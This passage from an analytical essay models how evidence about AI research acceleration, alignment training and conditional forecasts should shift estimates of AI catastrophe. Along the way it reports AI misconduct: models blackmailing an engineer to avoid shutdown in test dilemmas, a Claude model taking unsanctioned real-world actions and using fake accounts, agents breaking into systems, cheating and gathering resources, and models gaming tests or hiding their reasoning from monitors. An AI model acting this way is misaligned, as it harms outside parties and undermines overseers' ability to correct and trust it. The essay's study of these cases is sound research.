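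Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if training compute is ruled out, growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments could still explain part of the speed-up. When Tadepalli accounted for that growth, AI's share of the speed-up fell below half.

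The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of progress on the ordinary Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's rate showed no such change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have been getting the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, only later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change, because they weren't good enough yet.

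Even the cause of that earlier acceleration is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and longer written reasoning within the same few months. Progress accelerated around then on three of Epoch AI's four measures, but not on the fourth, a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

An industry-wide trend can also speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI companies' total revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose.

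### How much the cause matters

Suppose reasoning training had a 50% chance of doubling Anthropic's pace around now under either worldview, and AI assistance had a 40% chance under H and a 10% chance under L. If either cause is enough by itself, the chance of a doubling would be 70% under H (100% − 50% × 60%) and 55% under L (100% − 50% × 90%).

| What the forecaster learns | Probability of H | Catastrophe by 2100 |
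|---|---|---|
| Only that the pace doubled | 56% | 14.1% |
| Reasoning training was enough to double it | 50% | 12.9% |
| Reasoning training did not double it, so AI assistance did | 80% | 19.3% |
| AI assistance was enough with 70% probability | 68% | 16.7% |

The last row is for someone who partly trusts METR's attribution. The doubling alone makes it 40% likely that AI assistance was enough, and METR's evidence might raise that to 70%. H has an 80% probability if AI assistance was enough and 40% if it wasn't, so its overall probability is 68%. METR's own figure of 80% can't replace the 70%, because it is a share of the speed-up rather than a probability.

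For the forecaster who sees only a partial link between scaling being easy and control being hard, the catastrophe estimate in the last row would be 14.7%, up from 12.6%.

Some evidence remains even if AI labour didn't speed up progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better models. Someone who accepts that progress sped up but doubts that AI labour caused it must conclude that effort produces better models more easily than they thought. That could also favour H. If the boost from reasoning training had a 60% chance under H and a 40% chance under L, confirming it would raise the probability of H from 50% to 60%.

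Davidson updated strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. A twofold speed-up from labour rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would already have stopped such gains, though a shortage could still start to matter later.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published results for 13 base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. It measured their log-perplexity on its own code, which it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each piece of text that came next, so a lower score is better.

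Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity over time. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

That ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. If the total fall had been spread evenly from late 2022 to late 2026, the rate would have been a little under 0.05 a year, only about twice the earlier rate.

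gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a plausible reason for such a delay. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the Spud model, from about March 2026, in much the same way. Spare computing power would then have allowed several larger training runs in quick succession. gw considers this the default explanation, and it doesn't require any contribution from AI.

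A lower loss can come from larger training runs, better data or better methods, and the loss curve alone doesn't show which. The curve also leaves out gains from later training, such as those in the Claude Sonnet models. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

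OpenAI's loss departed from its earlier trend in 2026, but two broader measures of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use long outputs. One model might predict the next piece of text better than another but gain less from a long chain of reasoning.

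Mowshowitz thinks the data should increase confidence that progress is accelerating, though he mentions worries about a change in how the models split up text and about the small amount of test data. The acceleration in pretraining is probably real, but it is weak evidence for H, because gw's explanation fits the timing well and involves nothing that L made unlikely. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise H from 50% to 55%.

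### Research tasks done by agents

OpenAI's figures on its own agents are more direct evidence of AI doing research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

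Those percentages depend on which tasks researchers delegate to agents. If they delegate only work they expect agents to manage, the success rate will overstate the share of all research that AI can do. But if they delegate harder tasks as their trust grows, it will understate how much agents have improved since March.

If the 46% applies to all research work and agents' successes take none of people's time, people have only 54% of the work left to do and can finish the whole 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). By Tadepalli's formula, research would then speed up by a factor of only 1.4 (1.85^0.55). Time spent checking the agents' work would lower this figure, while agents' help on tasks they can't finish alone would raise it.

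OpenAI had also warned in a September post that overall progress would probably not grow as fast as measures such as the number of experiments. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users used up to $23,000. Some of the growth in agents' output therefore comes from higher spending, though a higher success rate on tasks of the same length mostly reflects better models.

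### Less time to react

AI that improves AI may also make the arrival date of advanced AI matter more. If AI research speeds itself up, people may have only months to study each new level of ability, so they would have to do most of their preparation beforehand. With years at each level, they could prepare as they went, and a later start would help only a little. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds.

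To include this in the model, a forecaster might raise H's risk from 25% to 35% for early arrival and from 20% to 25% for late arrival, and leave L's risks unchanged. With both worldviews still at 50%, the catastrophe estimate rises from 12.9% to 17.1%, and the direct effect grows from 3 to 5.5 points. A forecaster who already assumed a rapid climb when choosing H's 25% should not make this adjustment, because it would count the climb twice.

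A fast pace of research adds danger because much more capable models might soon follow today's. It doesn't mean that today's models are themselves dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, although they may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

AI can also speed up the preparation. OpenAI argued in a September post that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment and on defences against other AI systems. If safety research sped up as much as other AI research, researchers could do the same amount of it in less time, but laws and international agreements would still take as long as before. Companies could also choose to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so (Chan and Huamani,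 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's own pace of AI development was then about twice what it had been a year earlier.

### When forecasters already expected the result

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, revised its timelines several times in 2026. The revisions show that the same kind of news can have very different effects on a forecast.

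*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The date moved partly because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected, and partly because of reanalysis, including a new version of METR's time-horizon measure.

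In August the forecast timelines shortened only slightly. The group told a reader that OpenAI's Astra model had not influenced its forecasts, because it already expected more powerful models every few months. If a forecaster gives a result a 90% chance, seeing that result can raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to at most 56%.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's report on Anthropic implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. He had also given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", good enough for a company to replace all its human researchers, would arrive before 2029. After the report, every forecaster in the group thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027.

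People with slower forecasts can find even routine results surprising. In late 2025 the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test had only 15 problems, and earlier models had together solved three of them, so this was a smaller leap than the dates suggest.

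Forecasters can state their expectations before a result arrives. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says its author would shorten his timelines substantially if AI was speeding up Anthropic's staff much more than he thought. He guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if the speed-up was much smaller than they thought.

A large change in the timeline may still not change the catastrophe estimate much. Someone who gives H 95% and is certain that AI will arrive by 2040 has an estimate of 23.9%. Moving their expected date from 2029 to 2027 doesn't change that estimate, because both dates count as early in the model. If they also decide that such rapid progress leaves too little time to react, and raise H's risk for early arrival to 35%, their estimate rises to 33.4%.

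## Evidence about how models behave and whether they can be corrected

Other findings change the estimate of catastrophe but not the estimate of when advanced AI will arrive. Suppose developers discover a training method that makes AI systems much less likely to deceive the people who oversee them. That would make AI less dangerous whenever it arrives, but it would not increase the supply of chips or be evidence about whether larger models will be more capable.

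To put this in the model, the forecaster lowers the chance of catastrophe under H and changes nothing else. If the method would prevent a fifth of the catastrophes under H, the 25% for early arrival becomes 20% and the 20% for late arrival becomes 16%. H's overall risk is then:

71% × 20% + 29% × 16% = 18.8%

L's overall risk is still 2.2%, so the catastrophe estimate falls from 12.9% to 10.5%. The chance of early arrival stays at 44%.

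Lowering the probability of H, which combines easy scaling with hard control, would distort the timeline. A forecaster who cuts it from 50% to 33% because AI looks easier to direct also cuts the chance of early arrival to 35%, despite having learned nothing about scaling. If they treat scaling and control as independent, the same evidence lowers the catastrophe estimate from 12.3% to 9.0% and doesn't change the timeline.

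In practice the date may move slightly, because companies slow down when their models misbehave. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in 2026.

### Does alignment training carry over?

Developers can't train an AI system on every situation it will meet, so they should lower their estimate of H's risk only if training also improves behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether it does, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

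Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers then trained the model on examples quite different from the test, in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This worked as well as the best direct training, with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement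 learning.

The success of direct training is weak evidence, because a developer can teach a model to pass a particular test under either H or L. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. The result with advice is stronger evidence, because there is less reason under H to expect good conduct to carry over from giving advice to taking action. A forecaster might have given this result a 30% chance under H and 60% under L, which favours L by a factor of 2.

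There are reasons to use a smaller ratio. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from exploiting flaws in its rewards, and they call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem.

By December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

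The May and December findings are compatible. In May the obvious method carried over badly and a few carefully built ones carried over well. The catastrophe estimate depends heavily on whether developers can tell which of their methods worked before they rely on the model. This may be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for overseers to read. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

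Earlier research had shown that models trained to give wrong answers in one narrow area, such as writing insecure computer code, can go on to misbehave in many others. OpenAI researchers found an internal pattern behind this change and could make a model behave better or worse by adjusting it, which points to a possible remedy.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values they should have, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Developers can use such documents to steer a model, and Li and colleagues used them to reduce misbehaviour substantially. But the result also means that good training examples don't by themselves determine what a model learns from them, which is one of the reasons people give for H.

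### How often do models misbehave?

Two Anthropic investigations give very different impressions of how often AI models misbehave. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. But *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found only four serious incidents. That search didn't cover the UK test.

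The first rate is about one in five and the second is less than one in a hundred million, mostly because the models had different opportunities to act. The UK testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards, whereas most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to harm an outsider. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access found three of the four incidents, a rate of one in 47,000. In all four, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation, so these cases are weaker evidence that it will knowingly harm real people.

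Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have realised they were in a test. Better training would favour L. If models behave well when they recognise a test, a good result is about as likely under H as under L.

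Benchmarks have a similar weakness, since training may teach models to game them, as Cotra points out. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working as an alignment researcher, improved other models' scores on all ten kinds of failure it tried to fix. This is encouraging for the speed of safety research, but Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Until someone rules out gaming, better scores should be given a likelihood ratio close to 1.

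### Good behaviour by weak models

Catastrophe under H requires a system that is both badly directed and powerful enough to do enormous damage. Lack of power may be the only reason today's models don't cause a catastrophe.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that misaligned actions by the company's summer 2025 models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to July 2026, put the risk from misalignment one step higher, at "low". It lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

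In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's risk estimate of "low" as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

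If they had agreed because alignment training was working, their judgement would be evidence for L. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one under either worldview, so its harmlessness has a likelihood ratio near 1. H's 25% and 20% are also estimates about much more capable AI, so a low risk from the models of July 2026 is no reason to reduce either number.

More testing can't fully solve this problem. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Developers can't safely test a system on dangerous inputs, so they have to make it behave well on safe ones and hope that this carries over. Weak models encounter almost only safe inputs. This is how evhub, an Anthropic researcher, can call most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*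 (2025) and still be very worried about future ones.

Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* makes the same point with a patient who takes increasing doses of an untested drug. The doctor warns each time that the next dose might be unsafe. The patient is fine after 100, 250 and 500 milligrams, concludes that the doctor is a fraud, and dies after taking 1,000. Surviving the smaller doses was not strong evidence that 1,000 milligrams would be safe.

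They were still some evidence, though. If H gives each new generation of models a 2% chance of causing a disaster and L gives it none, three generations without a disaster have a probability of 94% under H (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98) and 100% under L. Seeing three such generations lowers the probability of H from 50% to 48.5% and the catastrophe estimate from 12.9% to 12.5%.

### Can anything count against the high-risk worldview?

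If H is compatible with good behaviour by weak models, and people also cite bad behaviour as evidence for it, a sceptic may reasonably ask whether it is testable. In its least testable form, H predicts that AI will behave well until it is strong enough to win, and that nobody will survive to record the evidence confirming it.

The reply is that people who hold H have to say in advance which observations would count against it and how probable each one is. The table lists some candidate observations, using invented probabilities and a forecaster who starts at 50% on H.

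| Observation | Probability under H | Probability under L | H if it happens | H if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots cause no serious harm in a year of ordinary use | 97% | 98% | 50% | 60% |
| Alignment training carries over to very different situations, even in the most capable models | 30% | 60% | 33% | 64% |
| Auditors reliably find bad goals that colleagues have secretly trained into a model | 40% | 70% | 36% | 67% |
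| Models behave as well when they think nobody is watching as they do in obvious tests | 20% | 60% | 25% | 67% |

The first row describes the good behaviour people mention most often, but it barely affects H. The other three would lower H a good deal, and researchers can look for them before AI becomes dangerous.

Some defenders of H have been vague about this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, on the book's website, considers whether Claude cares about being harmless and calls the situation "messy and ambiguous". It suggests that a tangle of context-dependent mechanisms, rather than settled preferences, drives today's models. This may well be right, but it is compatible with almost any behaviour.

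*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year after the book came out, in which AI agents escaped their developers' control and coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Such events were less probable under L than under H, so they are evidence for H. To work out how strong that evidence is, a forecaster would need the probabilities that both sides gave these events in September 2025.

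H is also easier to test if its supporters expect trouble soon. If they expect a 2% chance of disaster with each generation of models, three generations without one barely change the probability of H. If they expect a 50% chance, the same three generations would lower that probability from 50% to 11%. Someone who thinks today's models have nothing in common with dangerous AI can dismiss almost all such tests, but then they can't cite today's misbehaviour as support for H either.

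Supporters of L should also specify which failures of control would change their minds, so that they can't dismiss each one as a bug that engineers will fix.

### Should a small disaster raise the estimate?

An AI-caused disaster that kills some people but falls far short of a global catastrophe could move estimates of catastrophe in either direction. It would be evidence that AI is hard to control, which raises the estimate, but it might also frighten companies and governments into acting, which lowers it. A question that forecasters in *Conditional Trees* ranked as highly informative avoided this ambiguity by specifying that the response would be ineffectual.

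We can use the model to calculate how strong a response must be to cancel the bad news. Suppose the disaster was twice as likely under H as under L.

| H before | Catastrophe before | Catastrophe after, with no response | Cut in H's risk that would cancel the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 41% |
| 50% | 12.9% | 16.4% | 23% |
| 90% | 21.4% | 22.4% | 5% |

(The two-worldview model also moves the arrival date forward here. Treating scaling and control separately gives similar changes in the catastrophe estimate without moving the date.)

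The same event can reasonably make a sceptic more worried and a worried person slightly more hopeful. A sceptic would need a very large response to end up less worried, but for someone already at 90%, a response that prevents a twentieth of the catastrophes under H is enough to offset the bad news.

Society's response to a warning should lower a forecaster's risk estimate only if it is stronger than the forecaster expected. Most people who give H a 25% risk already assume that society will react to some warnings, so if they lower their estimate when it does, they count the reaction twice.

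After OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", where METR's president testified (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Several researchers and company leaders called for slower AI development. Anthropic also had incidents, which it attributes to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

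Anthropic had already described both alignment problems in earlier reports on its models, so anyone who had read those reports should have been less surprised by the incidents and should raise H by less. But the problems persisted after the company documented them, and larger changes came only after its models had affected real systems. This is some evidence that developers respond more to damage than to written warnings, which is a bad sign if the first serious damage from a more capable system could be irreversible.

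A company's response to an incident is also hard to measure. Slower training and tighter security probably reduce the risk, but Cotra considers companies' safety claims too imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove. A company could also train its models on situations resembling the last incident. The experiments with Claude suggest that this can remove the visible misbehaviour but leave much of the other misbehaviour in place. If so, months without another incident would be poor evidence of safety.

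Some people would lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe after a small AI disaster, because they expect the warning to bring about the controls that AI needs. For the same reason, they should raise their estimate if no such disaster has happened as AI approaches the point where mistakes become irreversible.

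## Checking the result against forecasters' conditional estimates

The likelihood ratios and risks in the model are one person's judgements, so it helps to compare its updates with those other people say they would make. A *conditional forecast* is a probability given on the assumption that another event happens, for example a 10% chance of catastrophe if AI investment collapses by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected many such forecasts about AI.

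### How informative is an answer?

To calculate a question's value of information, the expected change in a person's estimate, the institute measures each possible change as a divergence between the old and new estimates. If p is the old estimate and q is the new one, then

divergence = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)),

with logarithms to base 10. The divergence is zero if the estimate stays the same, and it grows as the new estimate moves away from the old one.

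Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and in that case she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her two possible new estimates must average out to 20%, so if AI can't do this by 2030 her estimate has to be

(20% − 35% × 28%) ÷ 65% = 15.7%.

The divergence is 0.00797 for the rise to 28% and 0.00267 for the fall to 15.7%. Weighting each by its probability gives the value of information:

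35% × 0.00797 + 65% × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

The best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe happens, moving Alice's estimate to 100% or 0%. That question's value is 20% × log(1 ÷ 0.2) + 80% × log(1 ÷ 0.8), or 0.2173. Alice's question is worth 2.08% of that maximum.

Sceptics need this comparison with the maximum because they start with little uncertainty for evidence to remove. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% has a smaller raw divergence than a move from 15% to 18%, but its share of the maximum is about six times as large.

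The same calculation works for the two-worldview model. (The row on new skills assumes a 30% chance of a surprise under H and 10% under L, and the row on investment uses the earlier example of a collapse.)

| What the forecaster learns | Possible new estimates | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Which worldview is true | 23.6% or 2.2% | 15% |
| Whether AI arrives by 2040 | 20.8% or 6.7% | 6% |
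| Whether AI investment collapses, with no cause given | 8.9% or 14.7% | 0.9% |
| Whether a larger model gains skills nobody trained it for | 18.2% or 11.5% | 0.8% |
| Whether resources are plentiful or tight | 13.1% or 12.3% | 0.02% |

Nobody can look up which worldview is true, so real questions will score far below 15%. The model's main prediction is that news about resources alone should score far below everything else.

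### What 22 forecasters said they would do

In April and May 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, debated online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

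The researchers started from about 250 ideas. They chose 33 for forecasts that took about ten minutes each and four for forecasts that took about an hour. Participants estimated the chance of each event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen, as in Alice's case. The table gives the median answers for five of the events.

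| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 10% | 25.8% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI capabilities research for at least six months | 5% | 9% | 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
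| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 25% | 16% | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| The computing power needed for a top benchmark score falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 32% | 23.1% | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can plan how to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |

For the worried group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether leading alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates, which scored 2.43% of the maximum. A war between major powers scored 2.04%, an agreed theoretical solution to alignment 1.51%, and the evaluators' finding 1.35%. The investment collapse scored 0.67%, bug-free code 0.48%, the pause 0.27% and the efficiency jump 0.06%. Six questions, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year, scored zero for the median person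 in each group.

The question that scored highest for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would come to see more risk (1.15%). The evaluators' finding scored 0.90% and would have raised the sceptics' median estimate tenfold.

Questions about control therefore mostly score higher than questions about ability, as expected if the danger depends on how controllable AI is. But the question about an investment collapse, which seems to be about resources, scores higher than every question about ability in the table.

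### Why would a collapse more than halve the risk?

The worried participants' answers imply an overall estimate of about 24%, which would fall by 58%, to 10%, after an investment collapse. In the model, a collapse caused by a financial crisis lowers the estimate by only 4%, and a collapse of unknown cause lowers it by 31%. The model produces a similar fall, 57%, only when the forecaster knows that disappointing AI caused the collapse.

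The worried participants may have pictured exactly that. A fall to a quarter of the 2021 level is much worse than an ordinary recession and hard to imagine if AI is still making money. If so, their answers fit the common-cause view well.

The table's estimates for a collapse count against this reading, since people sceptical of the danger gave it a 5% chance and the worried group gave it 12%. If a collapse were mainly a sign that AI had failed to live up to its promise, the sceptics should have thought it more likely. But the sceptics are a poor stand-in for worldview L, because they weren't especially doubtful about AI's abilities and gave powerful AI by 2100 a 90% chance.

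The sceptics would also halve their estimate after a collapse, probably for a different reason. Many of them expected AI to become very powerful eventually, but too late to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues think a slowdown would make these sceptics more confident of that. For them, the change is a direct effect, and much of it comes from the 2100 deadline.

### Two readings of a conditional forecast

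The researchers asked for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively", a phrase people can read in two ways. On an *all-else-equal* reading, they imagine adding the event to an otherwise unchanged world and estimate what it would cause. On an *all-things-considered* reading, they also consider what they would learn about the world from the event.

The all-else-equal reading changes only the arrival date, while the all-things-considered reading also treats the date as evidence about other conditions. In the model, the estimated probability of catastrophe is 14% for early arrival and 11% for late arrival on the first reading, and 20.8% and 6.7% on the second.

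Rosenberg and colleagues concluded from the participants' written reasons that most gave all-things-considered answers. They therefore warn against treating the answers as opinions about whether an event would be good or bad. For example, a government might regulate AI only after AI had become alarming, so someone could be more worried after hearing about the new law and still think that the law itself reduces the risk.

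All-things-considered answers reflect both a collapse's direct effect on the risk and the common cause that influences both, and we can't separate the two from the numbers alone. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a collapse a 12% chance and put the risk at 10% if it happens and 26% if it doesn't.

- Ana thinks delay makes no difference. She gives 60% to a worldview in which AI has a 39% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 40% to one in which it has a 2% chance. She gives a collapse a 4% chance under the first and 23% under the second, because she expects it to come from disappointing AI.
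- Ben is certain of his worldview. He thinks a collapse for any reason would delay AI long enough to lower the risk from 26% to 10%.

If investment then collapses because of a banking crisis unrelated to AI, Ana should stay at about 24% and Ben should drop to 10%. Their original answers were the same, so a survey that recorded only those answers would not have shown this difference.

Researchers could tell them apart by asking for one estimate if a banking crisis ends the investment and another if the newest models disappoint. None of the questions in the table specifies the cause, so the 10% doesn't show whether resource news should move anyone's estimate a lot.

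The answers about a pause are easier to interpret. The worried group's estimate would be less than half as high after an enforced six-month pause as without one, even though six months is too short for much safety research. The group probably thought a pause would show that rival countries can agree to restrain AI and enforce the agreement. In the model, that lowers the values in the catastrophe rows and has little to do with the date.

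### Medians can hide what people would do

The figures for each event come from different people. A participant with the median answers about the investment collapse would score 1.6% of the maximum value of information, but the group's median score was 0.67%. So the typical worried participant either expected a smaller change than the table shows or thought a collapse less likely.

The row on dangerous abilities has the reverse problem. The worried group's medians hardly differ (25% and 22.8%) and would give a score of only 0.05%, but the median score was 1.35%. Many participants would have changed their estimates substantially, but in opposite directions. One would have added ten percentage points because the finding meant shorter timelines. Others would have been reassured that evaluators had caught the problem by 2030. Some expected the shorter timelines and the better response from governments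 to offset each other.

The question closest to an arrival date was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. It was the most informative question for the worried group, at 8.93% of the maximum, but participants also disagreed about how such growth would change their estimates. Of the 22 participants, ten would have raised their estimate, eight would have lowered it and four would have left it unchanged.

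Some participants argued that AI this useful would also be dangerous, while others argued that people must have learned to control it. One participant pointed out that a year of such growth would mean humanity had survived that year with very advanced AI. Many informed people, including about half of the worried group, reject the model's assumption that early arrival is bad news.

War is another problem for the model. In an earlier example, a war made chips scarce and lowered the catastrophe estimate by 0.6 points. The worried participants thought a war between major powers would raise the risk, to a median of 40%, compared with 18.9% without one. They made these forecasts quickly and gave only brief reasons, but a war could plausibly push governments to rush AI into weapons and would make joint safety rules almost impossible. A forecaster who considers only a war's effect on resources would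 get even the direction of the change wrong.

### How stable are the answers?

Each group had only eleven people, so Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much the rankings depended on chance by drawing many new groups of eleven at random from their participants, allowing repeats. Only a few rankings were stable. Economic growth and the opinions of alignment researchers stayed near the top for the worried group, but most of the sceptics' order was noise. The efficiency jump ranked near the bottom in the real data but was about as informative as many other questions in the redrawn samples, so its score of 0.06% deserves little weight.

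More thinking time could also reverse an answer. One question concerned two AI-caused disasters, the second worse than the first. When worried participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate was 37% after such disasters and 23% without them. When they spent about an hour, their median estimate after the disasters was 17%, below the figure without them. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

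The calculated figures add another source of error, especially for likely events. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and gives bug-free code a 65% chance. If they say their estimate would be 25% with bug-free code, their estimate without it has to be 10.7%. If they say 27%, it has to be 7%. So a two-point change in a quick guess moves the calculated figure by almost four points. Rosenberg and colleagues also had to drop thirteen answers, about 2% of the total, that broke the rules of probability.

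People also may not update as they say they will. The worried participants often expected new AI policies to change their estimates very little. Yet six of them lowered their estimates during the eight weeks, and three of those six said the reason was the growing political response to AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tracks how forecasts actually change by regularly surveying the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Over the nine months to spring 2026, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. But these forecasts are about how much AI will matter, which includes its benefits.

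### What would change a superforecaster's mind?

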